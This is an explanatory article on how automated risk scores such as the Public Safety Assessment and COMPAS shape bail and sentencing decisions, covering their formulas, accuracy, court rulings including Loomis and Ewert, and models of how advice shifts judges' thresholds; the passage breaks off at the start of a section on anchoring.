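# Automated risk scores as advice: how they shape decisions that people formally make

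## What does it mean for a score to inform a decision?

A risk score is a number or rank, computed from recorded facts about a person, that estimates how likely a stated event is. In the United States, a judge deciding whether to release someone after an arrest often sees a score for the chance that the person will miss a court date or face a new charge. Police officers, prison staff, caseworkers and lenders see scores for violence, reoffending, long unemployment or default. In most of these settings, an official receives the score as advice and formally makes the decision. The usual phrase is that the score "informs" the decision.

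A risk assessment instrument is the whole tool that produces a score, including its questions, weights, cut-offs and printed report. Such instruments are common in American criminal justice. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 survey in which about two thirds of the counties reported using one before trial.

The process that leads from a person's file to an outcome has four steps. Staff first gather the inputs, such as entries in court databases or answers to a questionnaire. A formula then combines the inputs into a score. Next, a rule puts the score in a band, such as "medium" or "high", or attaches a recommendation to it, such as "release" or "cash bail". Finally, a person makes the decision. People often confuse the formula with the rule and speak of an algorithm that "recommends detention", when the formula has estimated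 a probability and somebody has separately chosen what that probability should lead to.

The last step also involves more than the score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on scores in criminal courts, points out that an instrument predicts only from recorded facts, while a judge can also draw on unrecorded information, such as signs of remorse, but is subject to noise, such as the effects of fatigue. The decision may not depend on prediction alone, since a judge can also weigh deterrence or retribution.

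### The Public Safety Assessment, step by step

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is easy to follow through all four steps because its formula is public. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, an American philanthropy, developed it in 2013 for decisions about release before trial. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) report in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* that the data behind it covered about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions.

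The instrument uses nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending at the time, earlier misdemeanour convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, missed court dates before that, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. It does not use race or gender.

Each factor carries a fixed number of points, which differs by the outcome being predicted. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the national initiative that supports courts using the instrument, lists every weight in its fact sheet *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), so anyone can score a case by hand. For example, a 21-year-old man might be under arrest for shoplifting, with another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed hearing in the past year.

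| Recorded fact | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One recent missed hearing | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 5 on a scale of 1 to 6 | No flag |

The last row comes from a conversion table, which compresses the points for failure to appear (0 to 7) and for new arrest (0 to 13) to six levels each. The violence total becomes a yes/no flag, which is yes at 4 or more points. *How the PSA Works*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, counts a citation or a summons as a "new criminal arrest," so the new-arrest score estimates further contact with the police, whether or not anyone proves a crime.

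In Dane County, Wisconsin, the site of a randomised trial of the PSA, a second formula called the Decision Making Framework turned the PSA's three estimates into one of two recommendations. One was a signature bond, which lets the person go on a signed promise to return. The other was cash bail, which requires a deposit with the court first. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) gives a simplified version of the rule, which recommends a signature bond if both six-level scores are below 5 and cash bail otherwise. A violence flag, a charge of certain serious violent offences, or extradition led to a recommendation of cash bail regardless of the other scores.

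The shoplifter scores 5 on the new-arrest scale, so the recommendation is cash bail. If he were 23, with the same record and charge, he would lose the two points for age, his score would drop to 4, and the recommendation would be a signature bond.

The judge in Dane County received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, sometimes details from the defence about the defendant's work, family and time in the area, and sometimes more from the prosecutor about the arrest or the record (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

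### Where the value judgements enter

No fact about past cases requires the line to be at 5. New Mexico data from Severson and colleagues give an idea of what such a line separates.

Severson and colleagues studied 10,872 felony cases and found that 71.9% of people with a new-arrest score of 4 had no new arrest or charge before their case ended, compared with 66.0% of people with a score of 5. If Dane County's figures were similar, its cut-off between requiring a promise and requiring a cash deposit would separate people with about a 28% risk of a new arrest or charge from people with about a 34% risk. Whether that difference justifies asking for money depends on how much jail a community will accept to prevent a given amount of crime. A lower cut-off includes more people who would reoffend, but also more who would not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice normative rather than empirical.

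The same holds for the words that name a band. In the US Bureau of Prisons' *Cut points used when calculating an inmates Risk of Recidivism*, the general "high" band starts at 44 points for men and 50 for women. The gap may well reflect different rates of reoffending, but someone still had to choose what rate to call "high".

The recommendation adds a choice about what should happen to people on each side of the line. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, note that the Decision Making Framework combined the scores with factors such as a jurisdiction's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour. The PSA's backers have since come to oppose that framework, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges courts to replace it with a Release Conditions Matrix, a local grid that pairs scores with levels of supervision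 for people whom the judge has already decided to release. The guidance excludes recommendations of detention or money bail and automatic increases for serious charges. It also advises against using orange and red in the grid, because those colours can needlessly worry decision makers. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Best Practices in Pretrial* (2021) gave Dane County the same advice. Under such a grid, the shoplifter's scores of 4 and 5, which once led to cash bail, might lead to monthly check-ins, with no change in the estimate of his risk.

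Local committees of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and others fill in the grid. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* acknowledges that a committee new to the PSA won't know how often people with each score succeed in its area. It also says that a person with no record scores very low even when facing a first-degree violent charge, and that many committees add special guidance for such charges. The same score can therefore lead to different conditions in different places.

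### COMPAS: a rank from an unpublished formula

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk-scoring tool that Northpointe, now Equivant, first developed in 1998. In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's highest court allowed a sentence informed by a COMPAS score, even though the defendant could not see the formula behind it.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, describe what outsiders know about how COMPAS calculates its scores. A questionnaire supplies 137 variables. Some are matters of record, and others come from questions such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above minimum wage. The software groups the answers into subscales, such as history of violence. It then multiplies each subscale and two age variables by weights and adds the results to get a raw score. The company's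 documentation gives the equation for violent reoffending but replaces each weight with the letter "w". When Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct the formula from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, they found that the scores did not change linearly with age, although the equation implies that they should. They could not confirm their reconstruction because only the company has the true formula.

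The reader of a COMPAS report sees a rank from 1 to 10. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), a rank of 4 means that 60% of a comparison group look riskier than this person and 30% look less risky. Ranks 1 to 4 typically count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Each agency chooses its comparison group, such as prisoners or people on probation, so the same answers can produce different ranks at different agencies. A rank also doesn't give the probability that someone will reoffend, because even in a group where hardly anyone reoffends, the tenth who look riskiest are labelled "high".

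Both instruments appear to be little more than weighted sums. Most of those now in use come from older statistical methods, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who found only one real application of advanced machine learning in this field, at Pennsylvania's parole board. This may be because the inputs are few and simple, mostly age and criminal record, so a more complex model would improve little on a simple one.

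### How accurate the scores are

A false positive is a person whom an instrument marks as likely to do something they would not have done. False positives can be common. In the New Mexico data, 87.3% of the 1,388 people with the PSA's violence flag had no new violent offence, so about 1,200 were false positives if a judge reads the flag as a forecast of violence. The flag carried some information, since 95.3% of people without one had no new violent offence. But there were so many more unflagged people that they accounted for more than twice as many of the violent cases. These figures cover only people on release, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

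A risk assessment instrument is well calibrated if, among people given a 20% risk, about 20% go on to have the predicted outcome. Such an instrument can still produce many false positives, because an event with a true probability of 13% usually does not happen. Researchers seldom report calibration. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues reviewed 36 validation studies in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (2022) and found that only two reported it, both of an instrument for sexual offences. In one of the two, the instrument had predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were.

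Researchers report the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The review by Desmarais and colleagues found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments. Fazel and colleagues found values from 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing instruments in independent studies with more than 500 people; small studies and studies by an instrument's own developers tended to give higher figures. *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage* (Ryland, Burghart and colleagues, 2025) covered 29 studies and found pooled values from 0.64 to 0.73, with the lowest for partner violence instruments. These scores rank a person who reoffends above one who does not roughly two times in three.

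Desmarais and colleagues describe the pretrial AUCs as mostly "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues describe broadly similar values as "poor to moderate". The dispute is partly about benchmarks, which vary between publications. A more practical limit for officials is that the AUC doesn't show what reoffending rate a band represents. An instrument could rank everybody perfectly whether its "high" band represented a rate of 30% or 70%, and a judge who sees only the word "high" cannot tell which.

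### Other officials, and the question of who decides

Most of the evidence comes from courts, but other institutions use scores in much the same way. Spanish police use VioGén, a system that rates the risk of repeated partner violence. Child-protection workers see scores beside incoming reports of neglect, employment offices score jobseekers' chances of finding work, and welfare agencies score claims for possible fraud. Credit bureaus score borrowers for banks, which then grant or refuse loans.

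The makers of these instruments tend to say that the human decides. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research states that the PSA does not replace judicial discretion, and Northpointe supports using professional judgement alongside its scores. The law usually accepts this account, so its protections apply to the human's decision. An official may have to give reasons, the person affected can answer them, and a court can review the result. The score counts only as something the official considered, so its weights, comparison group and cut-off can escape that scrutiny even when the score settled the outcome.

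## Why did a court allow a sentence informed by a secret score?

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held unanimously that a judge may consider a COMPAS risk score at sentencing, even though its formula is secret, as long as the score does not determine the sentence. The court accepted that the score had not determined Loomis's sentence, largely because the sentencing judge said it had not.

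### The charges, the score and the sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a short-barrelled gun. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, and the prosecutors dropped the other three. Under the plea agreement, those three became "read-in" charges, which a Wisconsin judge can still hold against a defendant when choosing a sentence within the legal maximum. Loomis faced a maximum of 17 and a half years.

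The judge, Scott Horne, ordered a presentence report, which gives a court background on the person it is about to sentence. It came with a COMPAS printout whose three bars showed that Loomis had a high risk of pretrial misconduct, reoffending and violent reoffending. The report also carried a warning that risk scores should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told Horne that the high scores were "factors in determining the appropriate sentence".

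At the hearing, Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because the crime was serious. He also said that Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk assessment tools suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Horne believed the prosecution's account of the shooting too, and counted it as a serious aggravating factor. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five more under supervision in the community.

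Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a judge could not tell from the printout whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne refused. He said he had used the score to corroborate his own findings, and the sentence would have been "exactly the same" if nobody had mentioned it.

### Three objections and the court's answers

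Loomis argued that the score had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways.

Loomis first argued that he could not check whether the score was accurate. Defendants in Wisconsin have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, which includes a right to review the presentence report. Loomis relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which justices of the US Supreme Court found that a judge had denied a defendant due process by sentencing him to death partly on information the defence never saw. Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could see his scores, shown as three bars, but not how the company had weighed the facts behind them.

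The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that Loomis had seen everything the judge saw. The printout listed 21 questions and answers about his record, which included 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could correct any wrong answers and use other evidence to argue that the scores were too high.

The justices found that studies disagreed about whether COMPAS predicts well. New York had judged its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison department had found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study for the same department found that the general scale met the conventional standard but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012 and had still not completed a test on its own population. The justices said they could not judge the science, and they responded to the doubts with written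 warnings.

Loomis also objected that COMPAS describes groups, while he had a right to an individualized sentence. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The court agreed that a sentence determined by such a score would raise a due process problem. But it reasoned that a judge who weighs the score with other evidence has more information about the individual and can disregard the score where it does not fit. The department expected its own staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases.

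Loomis's remaining objection was to the use of gender, because he believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. The state's lawyers said that it used the same questions for everyone and then compared men with men. Because the method was secret, the parties could not settle the point. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women. It also held that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on his gender. The court did not rule on equal protection, a separate guarantee, because Loomis had not brought a claim under it.

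### What judges may and may not do with the score

The ruling lets a Wisconsin judge consider a COMPAS score when diverting low-risk people from prison, assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and setting the conditions of probation or supervision. The judge may not use the score to decide whether a person goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and the score may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

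Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits, together with five cautions:

- The company has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
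- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Agencies must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change.
- The company developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

On the last point, the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* notes that the developer had told reporters the same thing.

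It is hard to see how a judge could separate the permitted uses from the forbidden ones. When the choice is between probation and prison, deciding that a defendant cannot live safely in the community means deciding to send him to prison. Horne's own explanation mixed the two. Diversion raises a similar difficulty. If a low score can keep one defendant out of prison, another may go there because he lacks one.

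The rules are consistent only if "determinative" means something like "sufficient alone". On that reading, a score may still decide the outcome for a defendant whose case is otherwise evenly balanced. Under a stricter reading, in which the score may never change a result, a judge would have no reason to look at it.

In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to define the limit more clearly. She wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, and she quoted a dictionary to show that considering means observing or weighing, while relying means depending. Her distinction has the same weakness, because a judge who weighs a score will sometimes find that the decision depends on it.

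Justice Shirley Abrahamson also joined the majority but would have required judges using a score to discuss its strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also disclosed how little the court had understood about COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it works and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the subject. Abrahamson wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," but her colleagues had turned the offer down without giving a reason.

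### The US Supreme Court declines the case

Loomis then asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear an appeal. In its *Brief in Opposition* (2017), the Wisconsin Department of Justice framed the question as whether a judge may consider a risk assessment without basing the sentence on it. The department thereby assumed an answer to the most disputed factual question, which was what part the score had played in his sentence.

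In March, the US Supreme Court (2017) asked the federal government for its opinion. The US Solicitor General's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* recommended that the justices refuse the case. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2017), the government's lawyers accepted that such scores raise "novel constitutional questions" but thought this a poor case for answering them, partly because Wisconsin had approved COMPAS only for narrow purposes and partly because Horne had said the sentence would have been the same anyway. On 26 June 2017 the justices refused to hear the appeal, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place without endorsing it.

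### How well the reasoning holds up

The court treated Loomis's chance to check the answers behind his score as a chance to check the score itself. If a clerk had recorded 12 arrests where there were 10, Loomis could have corrected the number, but he could not have learned whether the correction would lower his score by two levels or leave it unchanged. Nor could he have seen whether a weight or comparison group was unsuitable. The Public Safety Assessment's points are public, so a defendant can redo the sum and see that one birthday changes the recommendation. In the dispute over gender, neither Loomis nor the court knew how his score used it, yet the court concluded that its use improved accuracy.

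Researchers can test a secret formula by comparing its scores with what people later did, and this shows more about its accuracy than a list of weights would. But no one had completed such a test for Wisconsin, and a defendant awaiting sentence cannot carry one out. The court let judges use the scores without waiting for a study, but told them that none had been completed.

The court did not tell judges how far to discount a score, and some of its cautions do not even indicate a direction. Without a Wisconsin study, for example, judges cannot tell whether the scores are too high or too low. The caution about minority offenders seems to call for lowering a Black defendant's score. The court cited an analysis of Florida data, which Northpointe disputes, that found Black defendants far more likely than white defendants to receive a wrongly high rating, and white defendants more likely to receive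 a wrongly low one. A judge who took both findings literally would adjust scores by race, although Roggensack's opinion affirms that defendants have a right not to be sentenced in reliance on race. Judges are left to trust every score somewhat less, by an amount that each must choose. Horne passed sentence before the court had written most of the cautions, and the court upheld the sentence on the ground that he had given the score "little or no weight".

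That finding is the weakest part of the ruling, because Horne's own account was the only evidence of how he had weighed the score. At sentencing, he named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. Later, when Loomis was challenging the sentence, Horne said they had made no difference. He may have been sincere but mistaken, since he had seen the score before he chose the sentence and could not choose again without having seen it.

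The other factors do not show whether the score affected the sentence either. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS, but this shows only that six years was lawful. With a maximum of 17 and a half years, many sentences were lawful, and the score's effect is the difference between the sentence Horne chose and the one he would have chosen without it. A judge can nearly always cite the offence and the record as independent support for a sentence, whether the score added nothing or two years to it.

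COMPAS risk scores come largely from criminal history, according to the company's guide, which the court cited, so the score was not independent corroboration. When Horne said that it reinforced what he saw in Loomis's history, he was to some extent counting that history twice. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model with just four variables (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. If the score mostly repeats the record, however, it may also have made little difference to Loomis's sentence.

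One argument for the ruling is that judges predicted reoffending long before COMPAS existed, and nobody can inspect how a judge weighs the evidence. The court noted that many decisions, such as how long supervision should last, had often depended on a judge's intuition. If courts excluded the score, judges would still predict reoffending, but without the part of the prediction that researchers can test. Low-risk defendants would also lose an argument for staying out of prison.

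The ordinary rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing hearings. In sentencing Loomis, Horne took it as true that he had been involved in the shooting, which Loomis denied and no jury had found. That probably harmed Loomis more than the three risk scores did. The result is therefore easier to defend than the court's test, which would also uphold a sentence that the score really had decided.

### Indiana and Iowa

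The Wisconsin Supreme Court took some of its reasoning from the Indiana Supreme Court's *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender. In his presentence report, he scored 41 points, in the high band, on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R). A probation officer completes the LSI-R by rating matters such as employment, family and companions. A second test indicated a high probability of substance dependence. The judge mentioned both results and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

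The Indiana justices held unanimously that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance, and that judges should not use it to set the length of a sentence. They may use it to decide how the person serves the sentence, including what treatment to order and whether to suspend all or part of the term. According to the LSI-R's manual, the score has no role in setting a just penalty. But the two decisions overlap, because suspending part of a term changes how long someone spends in prison.

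Malenchik's lawyer had not received the scoring sheets before the hearing. The Indiana court answered that the defence could see the result and bring evidence against it, much as Wisconsin's court later would. It responded to the complaint that questions about family and money are discriminatory by pointing out that Indiana law already requires presentence reports to cover those subjects. It was more confident about the science than Wisconsin's court, declaring the tools reliable enough for sentencing and requiring no written cautions.

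A footnote in *Malenchik* shows how hard it is to tell what a judge did with a score. Because the transcript lacked punctuation at the crucial point, the justices could not tell whether the trial judge was citing the tests when he called the risk of reoffending "quite high" or when he said there were things to work on. They still concluded that he had not treated the scores as an aggravating factor. In a companion case reported by the Indiana Office of Court Services (2010), they also found no error in a judge's decision to disregard an LSI-R score, so a defendant in Indiana cannot insist that a score count as mitigation.

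The Iowa Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018) contains no holding that the use of a risk tool complied with due process. Justia's online case summary, *State v. Guise*, reports such a holding, and readers may find Iowa listed among the states that have approved such scores under the constitution.

Montez Guise pleaded guilty to burglary after kicking down his former girlfriend's door in breach of a no-contact order. The prosecutors recommended a suspended sentence with probation. His presentence report devoted one sentence to a tool called the Iowa Risk Revised, which indicated that he needed supervision "at an intensive level". The report gave no score or explanation. The judge rejected the plea agreement and sent him to prison for up to ten years. Her reasons included his need for intensive supervision, his record and his conduct while on release.

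A lower appeal court threw out Guise's sentence because it found no legislation authorising the use of the tool. The Iowa Supreme Court reinstated the sentence. The justices said that Guise had not made the argument about legislation. They also said they could not decide whether using the tool violated due process, because he had not objected at sentencing and the record contained too little information. He could still bring a separate claim that his lawyer had represented him inadequately.

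Justice Brent Appel agreed with the result but wrote at length about what a fair challenge would involve. He said Iowa law does not allow bare conclusions to be "mounted on spikes and paraded around our courtrooms" without statistical context. If the tool counted arrests that never led to a conviction, its score would indirectly introduce information that an Iowa judge may not consider directly. (Loomis's printout did include a count of arrests.) Defendants usually see the presentence report only a few days before the hearing. A serious challenge to a score needs an expert and probably several weeks, which a defendant in custody would spend in jail. Appel did not want to ban the tools, since sentencing by gut feeling has its own biases, but he thought a court should not use a score that the defendant has had no adequate opportunity to challenge.

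Later Iowa defendants met similar obstacles. In *State v. Headley* (2019), the Iowa Supreme Court again found that the defendant had failed to preserve his due process objection. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2020) then cited *Headley* as having rejected nearly identical complaints about risk scores, and the Iowa Court of Appeals (2021) held that state law allows the scores as "pertinent information". In March 2025 Ryan Allen objected that his assessment counted him as unemployed before prison, although he now had a job there. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2025) upheld his sentence, even though he knew exactly which input he disputed.

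### Canada puts the duty on the agency

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences in Canada, challenged five tools that prison staff used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. Staff had used some of the results in decisions about his security level, escorted absences and parole. He complained that nobody had checked whether the tools worked for Indigenous people; the case did not involve secrecy.

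In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine justices of the Supreme Court of Canada found that the prison service had broken the law. A statute requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that information about an offender is as accurate as possible. Government lawyers argued that this meant keeping correct records, which would have limited prisoners to roughly the check that Wisconsin offered Loomis. The majority disagreed, reasoning that if the appeal of these tools is that science can validate them, the service has all the more reason to make sure they are accurate. Two justices dissented on this point and read the statute as covering only facts such as age and criminal record.

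It was enough for Ewert to show that the service had known of credible doubts about the tools since 2000 and had kept using them without doing research it could have done. He did not have to prove that the scores were wrong. To keep using the tools, the service would at least have to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. The majority added that an inaccurate tool might also underestimate risk and endanger the public.

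The difference from *Loomis* comes more from the statute than from the constitution. Ewert's constitutional claims failed because, unlike his statutory one, they required him to prove harm, and his own expert could not say whether any cultural bias was slight or profound. The court declared that the service had breached its duty, but this did not invalidate any decision already made with the scores. Ewert would have to challenge each of those separately.

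## How can advice settle the outcome?

A judge can be free to ignore a score and still decide differently because of it. Suppose she rates the harm of detaining a defendant at 3 and the harm of a release that goes wrong at 10. If the release has a probability p of going wrong, its expected harm is 10p. Detention has the lower expected harm when 10p is more than 3, so she detains anyone whose risk she puts above 30%. This threshold is the harm of detention divided by the harm of a failed release. A score can change her decision by changing her estimate of the risk or by changing one of the two harms.

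### Changing the estimate

Suppose a judge detains defendants whose risk she puts above 30%. She reads a file, puts the defendant's risk at 20%, and plans to release him. Then she sees that his score is "high". Assume that people who go on to fail get this label twice as often as people who do not, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio of 2. A 20% risk means odds of 1 to 4. The label doubles them to 2 to 4, which is a 33% risk, so she detains him.

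A ratio of 2 is realistic, since the violence flag of the Public Safety Assessment had a ratio of about 2.4 in the New Mexico data. A "high" label that doubles the odds reverses the decision for anyone whose risk the judge had put between about 18% and 30%. A "low" label that halves the odds reverses it for anyone between 30% and about 46%. For everyone else, the score doesn't change the decision. Advice ought to work this way, provided that the label does not just repeat a criminal record the judge has already counted, as it may have done in Loomis's case.

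Lay people move their estimates towards a score. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, found that participants predicted defendants' behaviour slightly more accurately when they saw a score. This is harder to show for judges, because courts record their decisions but not the estimates behind them. In an earlier experiment that Green and Chen describe, 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence when they saw a risk assessment, and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. Real sentences in Virginia moved in the same directions. But a score could also produce such results by changing the downsides of each choice rather than the estimates.

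### Changing the blame

If a judge releases someone with a "high" score and he commits a crime, reporters and election opponents can point to the score. Suppose this raises the judge's loss from a failed release from 10 to 15. The risk above which she detains a defendant then falls from 3/10, or 30%, to 3/15, or 20%. Without the score, she would have released a defendant whose risk she puts at 25%. Now she detains him, although she thinks he is no more dangerous than before.

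A low score can protect a lenient judge in the same way. If she can answer critics by pointing to the defendant's "low" rating, her loss from a failed release might be only 7.5. Her threshold then rises to 40%, so she releases a defendant whose risk she puts at 35%.

The effects of belief and blame add up:

| What the "high" score changes | Threshold for detention | She detains if her own estimate, before seeing the score, was above |
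|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 30% |
| Her estimate | 30% | 18% |
| The blame | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 20% | 11% |

Blame matters so much because the public can see when a release went wrong but not when a detention was unnecessary. This is known as the selective labels problem. The Minneapolis Fed describes the same problem in lending, where nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

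Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates how a recommendation changes what real judges believe about a defendant's risk from how it changes the blame they might face. Pretrial officers in Kentucky were already telling judges whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but the scoring method stayed the same. If recommendations worked only by informing judges, this one should have had no effect, since it followed directly from a risk level they already knew. Yet judges became considerably more lenient in the cases it covered.

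This is the best evidence that advice can change professionals' decisions without giving them new information about the person. It is weaker evidence about their motives. Albright argues that the recommendation gave judges reputational cover, since the legislature would share the blame for a bad outcome. But some judges may have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes.

Albright also cites anecdotes that fit her explanation. After the bail law changed, judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, people called for the district attorney's removal after someone given low bail killed six people. They objected partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. A school therapist described how hard it is to hear that a patient is high risk when "you're just going to let them go".

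*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) offers a similar explanation for a puzzling result in Virginia. The state's risk assessment for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences fell overall after its introduction. Low scores may have given judges political protection for shorter sentences. Many judges said in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than locking up someone who would not have. Stevenson and Doleac did not test this explanation, which they call the "Willie Horton hypothesis" after an offender who featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. They also considered whether judges had overestimated the risk, but the instrument only ranked offenders, so it could not have shown judges that the whole group was safer than they thought.

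*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, found that judges in pretrial hearings selectively cited risk scores to justify punitive decisions. The judges were under pressure to get through heavy caseloads, protect the public and withstand public scrutiny. A score cited in this way may have had no effect on the decision.

### Recommendations as a reference point

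A judge may find it harder to be wrong after rejecting advice than after following it, even if nobody will ever criticise the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this formally in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. They draw on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people measure outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more than equal gains. In their model, the recommendation sets the reference point. Fear of audits or a public backlash would also make it harder to be wrong after rejecting advice.

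Their model counts detention as a cost only if the defendant would have behaved well. If a needless detention costs *a* and a failed release costs *b*, the judge detains when the risk is above

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

With costs of 3 and 7, the threshold is again 30%. A recommendation to detain adds an extra cost *d* to a failed release, because the judge has gone against the advice and turned out to be wrong. The threshold becomes

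*a* / (*a* + *b* + *d*),

which is 20% if *d* is 5. A recommendation to release adds an extra cost *e* to a needless detention, and the threshold becomes

(*a* + *e*) / (*a* + *b* + *e*),

which is 50% if *e* is 4.

A judge who is certain what the defendant will do is unaffected by the advice, since she runs no risk of being wrong. The advice affects her most when the case is hard. If the added penalty for going against the advice and being wrong is large enough, she departs from it only when she is certain. Otherwise she follows it, and her decision no longer reflects what she alone knows, such as how the defendant answered questions in court.

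McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this can make advice worse than no advice. In their main example, the judge sees one number between 0 and 1, the instrument uses another, and the defendant fails if the two add up to 1 or more. With costs of 3 and 7, a judge working alone loses 1.05 per case on average. The instrument recommends detention whenever its number is above one half. If the judge treats this purely as information, her average loss halves to about 0.53. If she is moderately reluctant to disagree, represented by an extra cost of 5 for wrongly ignoring advice to detain, her loss rises only to 0.54. But if she always follows the advice, she loses 1.25, more than she would without it.

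McLaughlin and Spiess did not test this theory on judges or anyone else. Albright's results fit the theory and the blame explanation equally well.

Some agencies also require officials to give reasons for an override, which takes effort up front whether or not the decision goes wrong. In the original model, suppose that justifying a release against a "high" score adds a burden of 1 in time and trouble for the judge. She now detains when 3 is less than 10p + 1, so her threshold falls to 20%. One unit of paperwork lowers her threshold as much as five units of blame did, because she does the paperwork every time she releases against a "high" score but is blamed only when a release fails.

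To override the recommendation, a Kentucky judge only had to say a few words, such as "flight risk", to the pretrial officer on the phone. Kentucky introduced this requirement together with the recommendation, so Albright's results cannot show how much even this small effort mattered.

Having to give reasons can also improve a decision. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on responsibility in organisations that use decision support, cites research showing that people who feel accountable examine their decisions more thoroughly and take in more information. This is an argument for asking officials for reasons even when they agree with the score. If only those who disagree have to give reasons, agreeing is easier.

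### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have already seen, even when that number is irrelevant or wrong. In the threshold model, an anchored judge moves her estimate further towards the score than the score's accuracy justifies.

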